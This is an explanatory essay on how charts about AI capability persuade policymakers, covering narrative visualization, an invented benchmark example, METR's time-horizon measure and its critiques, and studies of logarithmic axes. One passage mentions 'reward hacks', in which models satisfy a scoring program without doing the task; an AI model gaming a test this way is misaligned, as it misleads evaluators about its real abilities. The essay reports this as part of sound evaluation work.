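# Data storytelling about AI risk for policymakers: how charts persuade beyond their data, and how to detect it

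## How charts that tell a story differ from charts that explore data

Narrative visualization is the use of charts, arranged with text and emphasis, to tell a story the author has chosen. Data storytelling is the wider professional practice of combining data, charts and narrative to move an audience to a decision. Newsrooms, consultancies and campaign groups all do it, and lawmakers interested in artificial intelligence see a good deal of it. Much of the evidence on what AI systems can do comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which testers score AI models, and scores over time are easy to turn into a rising line. Some of the resulting charts alarm people, such as the time-horizon chart, which tracks the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. Others reassure people, and many are made to sell a model.

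An analyst draws exploratory charts to find out what the data contains, with no conclusion fixed beforehand. Often the same person later draws the one chart that tells a story, for a hearing or a slide deck. The audience sees only that chart and has to trust the work that led to it.

### Charts for finding out

John Tukey, a statistician at Princeton University and Bell Labs, gave exploratory graphics their standing. Friendly (2022), in *Rememberances of Things EDA*, traces the movement to a 1962 paper in which Tukey argued that data analysis should be practiced as a science rather than as mathematics. By Friendly's account, statisticians had for decades prized precise estimates from formal models and thought little of pictures. Tukey opens the first chapter of his 1977 book, *Exploratory Data Analysis*, by calling the activity "detective work".

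The analyst plots the data in a simple form, describes the main pattern (a straight line, say), subtracts it, and plots what is left over (the residuals). If the residuals also have a pattern, the first description missed something, so the analyst changes the scale or splits the data into groups and starts again. Nobody else needs to understand these charts, and most are discarded. They are useful because they can surprise the analyst. In a 1985 line that Friendly quotes, Tukey and a co-author praised pictures for prompting questions that the analyst had forgotten to ask.

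Textbooks tend to contrast exploration with confirmatory analysis, the formal testing of a hypothesis. The Columbia University statistician Andrew Gelman rejects this contrast in *Exploratory and confirmatory data analysis* (2010) because graphs and significance tests both check a model against data. If he is right, a chart can surprise only a viewer who expected something else. A legislator with no idea what a benchmark score should look like therefore cannot be surprised by one, and cannot use the chart the way Tukey would have.

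### Charts for telling

When the blogger Nathan Yau named the five best data visualizations of 2008, Gelman and Antony Unwin, a statistician at the University of Augsburg, did not much like any of them. In *Infovis and Statistical Graphics* (2011), a draft of an article that a statistics journal published in 2013, they attribute the disagreement to different goals. Someone exploring data makes thousands of graphs for one viewer, while someone presenting data makes a few graphs for thousands of viewers. On their account, statisticians want to supply the right comparisons and let readers judge for themselves, while designers of information visualizations want to catch the reader's attention and tell a story, often about an issue wider than the data. Gelman and Unwin think these aims partly conflict, because we discover something when the data depart from what we expected, but communicate by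 displaying a convincing pattern.

In *Tradeoffs in information graphics*, Gelman and Unwin (2012) replot Florence Nightingale's famous diagram of deaths in the Crimean War as a pair of plain line graphs. They call neither version better. Nightingale's diagram draws people to the subject and the line graphs make the trends easier to compare, so they would put her diagram on the front page and let readers click through to the line graphs.

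The article annoyed visualization researchers. Kosara, in *InfoVis Is So Much More*, called its view of the field "very distorted", and Gelman and Unwin conceded that they had made a serious error in equating a research field with newspaper infographics. Their contrast between goals still holds, and it is more useful than a contrast between fields because one analyst can have both goals.

*Narrative Visualization* (Segel and Heer, 2010) is the usual reference for what charts that tell a story look like in practice. The two Stanford researchers analyzed 58 examples, 71% from online journalism, 20% from business and 9% from visualization research. They chose the examples for variety and for clear sequences of events, so the percentages describe only their collection. They sorted the examples into seven genres: magazine style (an image set in a page of text), annotated chart, partitioned poster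 (several views on one sheet), flow chart, comic strip, slide show, and film. The genres differ mainly in how many separate scenes they have and how strictly they set the order in which a viewer sees them.

The paper's most lasting idea is a spectrum that applies across the genres, from author-driven to reader-driven. A purely author-driven chart presents scenes in a fixed order, with plenty of explanatory text and no interaction. A purely reader-driven chart has no set order or message, and the viewer can filter and rearrange the data freely. Most of the paper's examples fall between the two.

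The most common compromise among the interactive examples is the "martini glass". Viewers first follow the author's story along a single path (the narrow stem), then can explore the display themselves (the bowl). Segel and Heer found this pattern in a *New York Times* slide show about American budget forecasts. The viewer clicks through slides that pair a short text with a line chart, and learns that 80% of past deficit forecasts had been too optimistic. On the fifth slide, the text prompts the viewer to drag a slider to isolate the forecasts made in a single year.

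The bowl of the glass differs from Tukey's kind of exploration because viewers already have a conclusion by the time they reach the slider, and the designer may keep steering them. For example, a slide show on world poverty by the Swedish foundation Gapminder unlocks its controls with a prompt to use them "to see people in Asia moving out of poverty". Segel and Heer admire this and describe the interaction as a continuation of the story.

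In 2008 Minnesota Public Radio published an interactive chart of state employment by industry. The chart had hardly any story, and the station hoped that residents would find and share their own. Twenty-three people left 62 comments, but 25 of those came from the chart's producers, and most of the other visitors were visualization enthusiasts from outside the state. The chart's data also ended in 2007, while the news feature around it was about the 2008 slump.

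Segel and Heer take their definition of narrative from the *Oxford English Dictionary*, as an account of events in order with connections between them, and they read those connections as causal. A story therefore implies causes even when the data don't show any. Their first case study is a *New York Times* graphic of the baseball player Barry Bonds's career home runs. Where the line steepens, a shaded note dates the first reports of steroid use to the same season. Both facts are accurate, and together they will lead nearly every reader to a view on what caused the home runs.

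Segel and Heer examined designs and say they did not study whether viewers actually come away with such views. They left that question to future research.

### What the business handbooks add

Authors who teach data storytelling to companies make the same distinction but give firmer advice about what to show. *Storytelling with Data* (Knaflic, 2015) compares exploration to hunting for pearls in oysters: the analyst may have to open a hundred to find perhaps two. According to the book, beginners make the mistake of showing the audience all hundred, when they should show the two pearls. It adds that a presenter should always want the audience "to know or do something".

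The handbooks include two things that Segel and Heer's scheme lacks, a narrative arc and a closing call to action. Knaflic borrows the arc from theater, with a beginning that sets out a situation and throws it out of balance, a middle that develops the problem and explains what will happen if nobody acts, and an end. She advises presenters who believe they have no problem to report to think again, because a story without tension won't hold an audience. In *Effective Data Storytelling*, Dykes (2020) describes a row of dominoes running from data through information and insight to decision and action. Dykes distinguishes informing, which presents facts neutrally and leaves the audience to interpret them, from communicating, which guides people through the numbers and motivates them to act. INFORMS (2026), the professional society for operations research, also describes the goal as translating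 insights into decisions.

This advice is mostly sensible inside a company, where the analyst and the boss have roughly the same purpose and the boss can send someone back to the data. A legislator looking at a chart from an advocacy group or an AI developer has neither advantage. The handbooks also measure success by whether the audience acts, but people can act on data they have misunderstood. Knaflic and Dykes write largely from their own careers and workshops, so experiments on titles and stories are a better guide to how these devices affect a reader's beliefs.

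Turning an exploratory chart into an explanatory one can take only small changes. *exploring data is different than explaining data*, a post on the Storytelling with Data blog run by Knaflic's company, starts from a survey of how likely physicians are to prescribe various drugs. The author keeps the data and the chart type but makes the recommended action obvious by coloring the favorable answers green, deepening the green for the client's drug, and then writing the point out in words.

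### One set of scores, drawn twice

The same is easy to do with AI. Every number in this example is invented. Six models have taken a benchmark of 200 tasks, 50 in each of four types. In order of release, they solved 52, 55, 61, 60, 68 and 71 percent of the tasks. Thirty volunteers also took it and averaged 66 percent.

| Invented scores (%) | Coding | Mathematics | Documents | Planning | All tasks |
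|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 48 | 70 | 40 | 52 |
| Model B | 58 | 52 | 70 | 40 | 55 |
| Model C | 70 | 62 | 72 | 40 | 61 |
| Model D | 68 | 62 | 70 | 40 | 60 |
| Model E | 84 | 76 | 72 | 40 | 68 |
| Model F | 90 | 80 | 72 | 42 | 71 |
| Volunteers | 56 | 48 | 80 | 80 | 66 |

An analyst exploring these data might draw four small panels, one for each type of task. Each panel would have a vertical axis from 0 to 100, a dot for every model and a thin line at the volunteers' score. A bar through each dot would mark its 95% confidence interval, which shows how uncertain the score is. If we treat the tasks as a random sample of those that could have been set, the bar for a model that succeeds on a share *p* of *n* tasks reaches about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) to either side. With 50 tasks and a score near 50%, that is about 14 points each way.

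In the panels, scores in coding and mathematics climb steeply and account for 18 of the 19 points by which the average rose, while scores in documents and planning barely move. The best model is far above the volunteers in two panels, below them in a third, and at about half their score in planning. An analyst would now want to know whether models cannot plan or whether something is wrong with the 50 planning tasks.

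Now the analyst needs a slide for a legislative briefing. It has a single red line rising from 52 to 71, a dashed line marked "human level", and the headline "AI has overtaken humans". Underneath, in smaller type, stands "Lawmakers must act now". To get there the analyst did the following:

- averaged the four types of task, which removed planning from view;
- plotted the best score so far instead of every model's score, so that Model D's 60, the only fall in the series, vanished;
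- replaced four volunteer scores with one, and called thirty volunteers "human level";
- deleted the confidence intervals;
- cut the vertical axis to run from 50 to 75, so that a gain of 19 points fills three-quarters of the frame where it had filled a fifth;
- swapped separate dots for one thick colored line;
- changed a title that named the variables into a headline that gave the conclusion;
- added an instruction.

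None of the plotted numbers is false. Any one of the choices might be defensible alone, and the handbooks would recommend several of them. An average is a fair summary for many purposes, and a line of best scores is a reasonable way to show the frontier of the technology.

### Overreach

The takeaway is the conclusion a reader draws from a chart and would state if asked. Overreach is how far the takeaway goes beyond what the data support. The red line encourages all five kinds of overreach.

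A reader overreaches in scope by concluding that AI is now better than people at intellectual work, since the data cover 200 tasks and thirty volunteers. Treating Model F's lead over the volunteers as settled is overreach in certainty, because the interval around its average of 71 runs from about 65 to 77 and includes the volunteers' 66. Claiming that bigger computers produced the gains is overreach in cause, because the chart shows only scores and order of release, and the gains could equally have come from training the models on similar tasks. Predicting that the models will solve everything within eight more releases, at nearly four points a release, is overreach about the future, because all six models scored about 40% on planning.

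The last kind concerns action. Benchmark scores alone cannot show that Congress should license AI developers. That conclusion also needs premises about what harm the models could do, what licensing would cost and whether it would work. The opposite conclusion needs such premises too, so a lobbyist who printed only the planning panel, with its flat row of dots, could not use it alone to show that new laws are unnecessary.

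Under this definition, overreach is a property of the conclusion a reader draws, so nobody can identify it from the chart alone. Two people may look at the same red line, and one of them may conclude only that average scores went up. A conclusion can also overreach and still be correct. A reader who concludes that AI models will soon be much better at coding may have excellent evidence from elsewhere, but that conclusion goes beyond these six scores whether or not it turns out to be right.

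A chart can also tell a story without going beyond its data. The same table could carry the headline "Models now far outscore our volunteers on coding and math, and trail them badly on planning". That story is author-driven and has a twist, and the designer could color two panels red and gray out the others. It could even end with a request, for instance that the legislature's own advisers check the planning tasks before anyone relies on them. Teachers of data storytelling also urge restraint. MIT Sloan reports that an instructor named Kazakoff warns against adjusting data to fit an existing story line, and Knaflic calls it a mistake to plot actual figures and forecasts as one undifferentiated line. The *New York Times* budget slide show, which leads viewers through a story slide by slide, gave them good reason to trust forecasts less.

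Exploratory charts can mislead the person who draws them. The four panels above allow twenty comparisons between one model and the next (five steps in each of four types). If no model truly differed from its predecessor, and the analyst ran an independent test of each step at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The problem is worse with Knaflic's hundred oysters. Someone who tests a hundred hypotheses at that level should expect about five to pass even if the data contain no real effects, which is more than the two pearls she hopes to find. An audience that sees only the pearls cannot know how many oysters the analyst opened, and an analyst who has lost count is not much better off. The analyst can guard against this by checking a pattern on data that did not suggest it, in this case a fresh set of planning tasks or the next model.

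## What the time-horizon chart measures and what it leaves out

A score of 71 percent, like that of the best invented model, means little to anyone who has not seen the test. METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, reports its results in hours of human work, a unit that seems to need no explanation. Its time-horizon chart plots the length of the tasks that models can complete against the models' release dates, and the dots climb steeply. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that the *New York Times* compared the chart to Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip. They also credit it with helping to prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, including one from US Senator Bernie Sanders.

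METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time-horizon measure, reported that AI agents, models that work through many steps on a computer, could usually manage single steps but struggled to string them together. The time a human expert needed for a task also predicted well whether a model would succeed at it, so METR used human time to measure task length.

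### From a task to a dot

METR starts with a set of tasks, which its January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, enlarged from 170 to 228. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* mentions training a classifier, which takes a person about 45 minutes, and training an image model that resists attempts to fool it, which takes about four hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result, so the set excludes any job whose success depends on a colleague's opinion or takes a year to become clear.

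Next METR times paid, skilled professionals as they do the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Typically about four people attempt each task. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two hours and twenty minutes. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no valid timings, sometimes because too few people succeeded.

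Each model then attempts every task six times independently, with no human help and with limits on time and text. Reviewers check for "reward hacks", in which a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the job, and correct the scores. The time a model takes is not counted in the result. When models succeed, they are usually several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for two hours.

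METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures on tasks of known length. The curve gives the model's chance of success at every length, and METR plots a dot at the length where that chance is 50%, above the model's release date. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the fitting doesn't use release dates. The climb therefore comes from the data and isn't built into the method.

### One curve, two headlines

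Let *p*(*t*) be the chance that a model completes a task that takes people *t* minutes. METR assumes that the logit of *p*, which is the natural logarithm of the odds *p*/(1 − *p*), falls by a fixed amount each time the task doubles in length:

logit *p*(*t*) = α − β log₂ *t*

The number α is the model's logit on a one-minute task, and β is how much the logit falls each time the task length doubles. At 50% success the odds are even and the logit is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. For any other success rate *q*, the horizon is 2^((α − logit *q*)/β) minutes.

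A model with α = 4 and β = 0.5 has a 50% horizon of 2⁸ = 256 minutes, or 4 hours 16 minutes. For 80% success, the logit is ln 4, about 1.39, and the formula gives 2^5.23, or about 37 minutes. Someone could truthfully report either figure as the model's time horizon.

An improvement can also look large or small depending on the measure. Suppose the next model has α = 4.5 and the same β. Its 50% horizon is 2⁹ = 512 minutes, twice the current model's, while its success rate on one-hour tasks is 82%, up from 74%. A campaigner would report the doubled horizon, and a lobbyist who wanted lawmakers to relax would choose the eight-point gain.

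There may be no correct axis for a chart of AI capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always stands for the same amount of warming. Without such a unit, claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" depend partly on which measure someone chose to plot.

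METR's results for Claude Opus 4.5 could support two different headlines. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest METR had recorded at the time. The model's 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

Part of the explanation is the formula. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, explains in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR blog, January 2026) that a curve with only two adjustable numbers can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the best-fitting curve flattens, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model does no worse on short tasks.

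The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model with a two-hour horizon can have a much higher or lower chance on a particular two-hour task. METR looked at GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone deciding what to hand over to a model needs to know which group a job belongs to, and the dot on the chart doesn't show that.

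### How far a dot can move

METR's 95% confidence interval for the Opus 4.5 result ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. To compute it, METR repeatedly drew random samples from its tasks and runs, refitted the curve each time, and took the middle 95% of the estimates. Kwa insists that METR intends the error bars to be taken seriously, and admits to having no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

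The intervals grew as models reached the longest tasks in the set. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the set has few long tasks and their human times are more often guesses. METR then tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and put it at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. METR called measurements in this range unstable, declined to give a precise figure, and added a warning to the chart.

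The dots also move when METR changes its tasks. The January 2026 revision retested models that already had a place on the chart:

| 50% horizon, in minutes | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

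Nearly every new figure lies within the interval around the old one, but the figures fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which makes the line steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time (how long the horizon takes to double) fell from 165 days to 131. Over the whole period since 2019, it stayed at about 196 days, roughly the seven months METR first announced, though METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different mix of difficulties and says it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

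Even an honest speaker can choose among several growth rates. In the revised data, the doubling time was about 196 days measured from 2019, 131 from 2023 and 89 from 2024. A briefing that quotes one of these figures without its starting date omits information readers need to interpret it.

### The people who supplied the hours

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the human completion times are unreliable enough to invalidate the whole chart, and takes most of its evidence from METR's own papers. In the original version, 286 successful attempts covered 97 of the tasks, about three per task. METR found the engineers mainly through its staff's professional contacts. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, and only the fastest person on each task got the bonus for speed. Witkin calls it bizarre to measure how long something takes while paying people by the hour. The objection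 is fair, but Witkin doesn't estimate how much hourly pay slowed the engineers.

The evidence on expertise is better. METR tested some tasks from its own codebase, and the engineers who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times faster than the engineers it hired. If that gap held for every task, Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would shrink to between 16 and 58 minutes. It surely doesn't, since few outsiders can match a person who wrote the program. Still, METR writes that its times probably overestimate what experts need, and asks readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer with little background knowledge.

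METR and Witkin agree that the hours on the axis reflect how long a newcomer would take, but whether that ruins the chart is still disputed. Its defenders reply that only the trend matters. If every human time were five times too long, every horizon would be too, and correcting them would lower the whole line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope.

Witkin answers that the errors need not be uniform. A ten-second task takes everyone about ten seconds, while specialists might finish a "twenty-hour" task in two hours. Suppose the overstatement grows steadily with task length, from nothing on the shortest tasks to tenfold on tasks listed as 10,000 times as long. Those tasks would really be only 1,000 times as long, so the range would cover three powers of ten instead of four. The doubling time would then rise from 131 days to about 175, which is noticeably slower but still exponential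 growth.

Kwa uses the same arithmetic to argue that, because the tasks span roughly a factor of 10,000 in length, even errors that grow with length should have little effect on the doubling time. Kwa also reports a concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that METR might misjudge the acceleration of 2025 if it has consistently misestimated the lengths of the longest tasks. In the January revision, METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

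ErnestScribbler (2026), an independent analyst, has since tested much of this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by rerunning the analysis with the human times treated as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people shifts them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed attempts, which METR discards, raises them by 28 to 47%, because a person giving up after six hours is evidence that the task takes longer than six. Discarding those attempts therefore makes the horizons too short, the opposite of the errors Witkin stresses. Stronger engineers may also have taken the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data.

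Witkin also objects that models may have seen solutions to some of the tasks in training, a problem that better timings wouldn't fix. About a third of the tasks in the pool that supplied most of METR's set have solutions on the public internet.

### Whether ten times longer means ten times harder

On a logarithmic axis, the distance from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is the same as the distance from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a viewer will see the two increases as equal achievements. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, used METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models to test whether they are.

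In METR's equation, a task gets harder for AI by the same amount with each doubling of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line with a flexible curve, fitted to the data and shared by all 26 models. The curve is close to straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so a longer task in that range is hardly any harder for an AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

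To check that the flexible curve was not just fitting noise, they fitted it on some groups of tasks and used it to predict results on others. It was more accurate than the straight line on all twelve of their measures. The gain came largely from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 period. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest models, so the correction changes the chart's earlier points much more than its latest ones. They also write that they do not dispute the exponential growth.

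Their method also scores each model's ability directly, without reference to minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the corrected horizons did. The dots on METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of ability at software tasks, with a slightly wrong unit on the axis.

This is a question of construct validity, or whether a measurement captures what it is said to measure. Nguyen and Fithian address only part of it, because they assume that the tasks represent real work and that the human times are sound. Witkin disputes both assumptions. Human time also doesn't predict difficulty for every kind of task. METR found only a weak link between the two for tasks about understanding video. When OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job, which should reflect the hours it takes, did not predict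 whether a model would succeed, and Kwa still doesn't know why.

### What the tasks leave out

Kwa wrote the January list because readers were overstating the precision of the numbers and drawing conclusions the evidence didn't fully support. Several of the misreadings concern the kind of task being measured. METR's method gives similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to see and use a computer screen. A model with a five-hour software horizon would have a horizon of three to seven and a half minutes on those tasks. Kwa estimates that one 2025 model's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

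A manager can't delegate every job shorter than the horizon, because some jobs are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR can't measure horizons at that success rate. Estimating a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the work companies can automate. The model may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take a person longer to sort out.

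In METR's original paper, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. METR later found that success rates drop substantially when it judges work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic scoring program.

Kwa stands by the slope, which the note gives as one doubling every six to seven months over the long run, but puts much less weight on any single model's figure. Kwa also defends using the slope to project when models will reach month-long tasks, which is a separate and riskier step.

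METR's latest revision, published on November 20, 2026, takes up the question of judgment with a set that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by *The Information* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, between the 131 and 89 days of the January version, so the figure alone doesn't show that progress has sped up or slowed down.

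Models did worse on work that takes judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers grade them. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they fell short of people. Companies can train models by trial and error on tasks that a program can check. This is harder when people disagree about what counts as success or when it takes months to find out whether a model succeeded.

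Accounts of the evaluation-design result already differ. Newsroom America writes that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and Faisal writes that "no model cleared the bar". Yet Newsroom America also quotes METR's rating of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Someone who reads only the headline learns that models can't do this work, but not that they have been getting better at it. Newsroom America also says the original plot showed a doubling every four months, when METR's first estimate was about seven.

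### The chart beside work inside the companies

One day after METR's update, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) sharply criticized METR's chart. Naam compares horizons from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google report for work their own staff give to AI. At 80% success, Naam finds that the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on September 1, whose horizon Naam estimates at 26.7 hours, the ratios are 133 and 177. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

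Naam estimated the long horizons in this comparison by converting each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, into METR-style hours. METR did not measure them. The 26.7-hour estimate is for 80% success, and in May METR had called its own figures unreliable beyond 16 hours even at 50%. The big ratios therefore compare the companies' reports with a projection. Naam directs the article's title at METR's chart as well.

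The short horizons hold up better, at least for OpenAI. OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) on November 18. Its central figure, as given in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), is that agents succeed on 46% of the research tasks that staff give them and that would take a person two to four hours. This is consistent with the other OpenAI figure, a 12-minute horizon at 80% success. If those tasks typically take 170 minutes, a curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through both points, has a slope (β) of about 0.4. METR's two horizons for Opus 4.5 imply the same slope. The curve puts the 50% horizon at a little over two hours.

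Much of the drama therefore comes from the choice of 80%. At 50%, the time horizon is a working week on METR's tasks and two hours on OpenAI's, which is still a gap of nearly twenty to one if the models are comparable. OpenAI acknowledges a gap and, according to Newsroom America, says its models do less well on real tasks from employees than on the easier, more checkable ones in METR's original set.

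Naam answers several objections to the comparison, including one labeled "impossible tasks", which is that people sometimes assign jobs nobody could finish as described. Such jobs can lower an 80% horizon surprisingly far. If 15% of jobs are impossible, the earlier model with α = 4 and β = 0.5 must succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all jobs. Its 80% horizon then drops from 37 minutes to about 5 and a half, while its 50% horizon drops only from 256 minutes to 156. METR checks its tasks for such faults, but ordinary office work gets no such check.

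A single internal horizon also hides differences between types of work, as does the averaged red line drawn from the invented scores. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) breaks down the OpenAI figures this way. Agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs the finished model.

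A little over ten weeks before the November report, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no success rate. The length of task AI can do inside one company in one autumn can therefore be described as a few days, about two hours or about 12 minutes, depending on which tasks count and how often the model has to succeed.

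### Claims the chart supports

Leading models can now complete far longer software, machine-learning and security tasks than their predecessors could, where length is the time a task takes people. The tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program. The length of the tasks models can complete has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, doubling every three to seven months depending on the starting date and the set of tasks.

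The chart can also separate models that are far apart. On the revised tasks, GPT-4's interval ran from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes and Opus 4.5's from 170 to 729, a gap too large for any dispute about hourly pay to eliminate. The chart can't show whether one company's new model is 10 or 20% ahead of another's, though announcements of new models emphasize leads of about that size.

A caption that stayed within the data would read "Length of self-contained software tasks that AI models complete about half the time, measured in hours for a skilled person new to the task." Because this is dull, a press officer would shorten it to "AI can now do a week's work", which leaves out the type of task, the success rate and the fact that the hours are for someone new to the task. An official deciding whether an agency could hand its casework to a model needs those details.

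AI models can outgrow a test within months, which is useful to know when writing rules that depend on such tests. In January 2026 METR more than doubled its number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer. By May a model had reached the limit of what the tasks could measure.

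## How axes, trend lines and extrapolation take readers past the data

METR's chart ends at the newest model, but most of the political argument is about what comes after it. To predict a date from the chart, a reader has to judge how fast the line is rising and then extend it, and the choice of axis affects both steps.

### The same growth on two axes

In an invented series, the time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every six months, reaching 256 hours after four years. On a linear axis, where equal distances mean equal amounts, the first two years of growth (from 1 hour to 16) fit into the bottom sixteenth of the chart, and the last six months fill the top half. A viewer sees a long flat stretch and then a surge in the fourth year. But the growth rate never changed, and if the chart had ended two years earlier, the surge would have appeared in the second year. Any steady exponential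 bends sharply upward near the right-hand edge of a linear chart, wherever the chart ends.

The flat stretch also misleads. In August 2026 Elon Musk posted a bar chart with this shape and the words "AI is a supersonic tsunami". Novak (2026) pointed out in *No One Knows What the Hell Elon Musk's AI Graph Means* that the chart had no vertical axis, so nobody could tell what was growing. An arrow labeled "it's so over" pointed to the tiny bars of late 2024. If the quantity was doubling steadily, it was growing at the same percentage rate then as in 2026, and those bars look tiny only because the later ones are so tall.

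On a logarithmic axis, the invented series becomes a straight line because every doubling takes up the same height, whether it adds one hour or 128. A reader who mistakes the axis for a linear one will think progress has been steady and unremarkable.

Logarithmic axes also shrink error bars. The bar for the early Claude Mythos Preview, from 8.5 to 55 hours, covers almost half the height of a linear chart that runs from 0 to 100 hours. On a logarithmic axis from one second to 100 hours, it covers about a seventh.

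Changes in growth rate are also hard to see. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* plots the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, on a logarithmic axis. The line looks nearly straight, but revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. The slope on such a chart is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so the line was about 1.8 times as steep in 2026 as in 2024. When readers can't tell by eye whether a line bends, a lineup test, in which viewers try to pick the real chart out of simulated ones, gives a better answer.

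### What experiments found

In the experiment closest to a policy briefing, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 US residents the same COVID-19 death counts on either a linear or a logarithmic axis (*The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*). When asked a basic question about whether one week had seen more deaths than another, 84% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 41% of the logarithmic group. The logarithmic group also made less accurate predictions, and the two groups differed in how worried they were and which policies they preferred.

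The effect on policy preferences is less certain than the effect on understanding. In a similar survey experiment the same year, Sevi and colleagues found that showing Canadians COVID-19 cases on a logarithmic rather than a linear scale had no effect on their support for confinement (*Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support for Confinement*).

Scientists misread logarithmic axes too. Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2018), in *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation*, surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America and received 988 responses, 623 of them complete. Each ecologist saw graphs drawn at random with either two linear or two logarithmic axes. Overall, 93% interpreted the linear graphs correctly, compared with 56% for the logarithmic ones. On one question, the figures were 86% and 9%.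 METR's chart has only one logarithmic axis, so these percentages don't apply to it directly, but they are a reason not to assume that a busy legislative aide will read such an axis correctly.

In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend the trends in scatterplots, by pointing or by giving a number. People extended straight-line trends accurately but consistently underestimated exponential growth when the points were noisy. A logarithmic axis reduced this error, as did knowing more mathematics.

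A logarithmic axis makes it harder to see how much a quantity has grown but easier to see where steady growth leads. Romano and colleagues found that people made worse predictions with a logarithmic axis, which seems to contradict this, but the likely reason is that the pandemic's curve was already flattening, while the curves in the later experiment were exponential. A designer with room for two charts should show the data on both a linear and a logarithmic axis.

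Only Romano's and Sevi's teams measured policy preferences. None of the four tested legislators or their staff.

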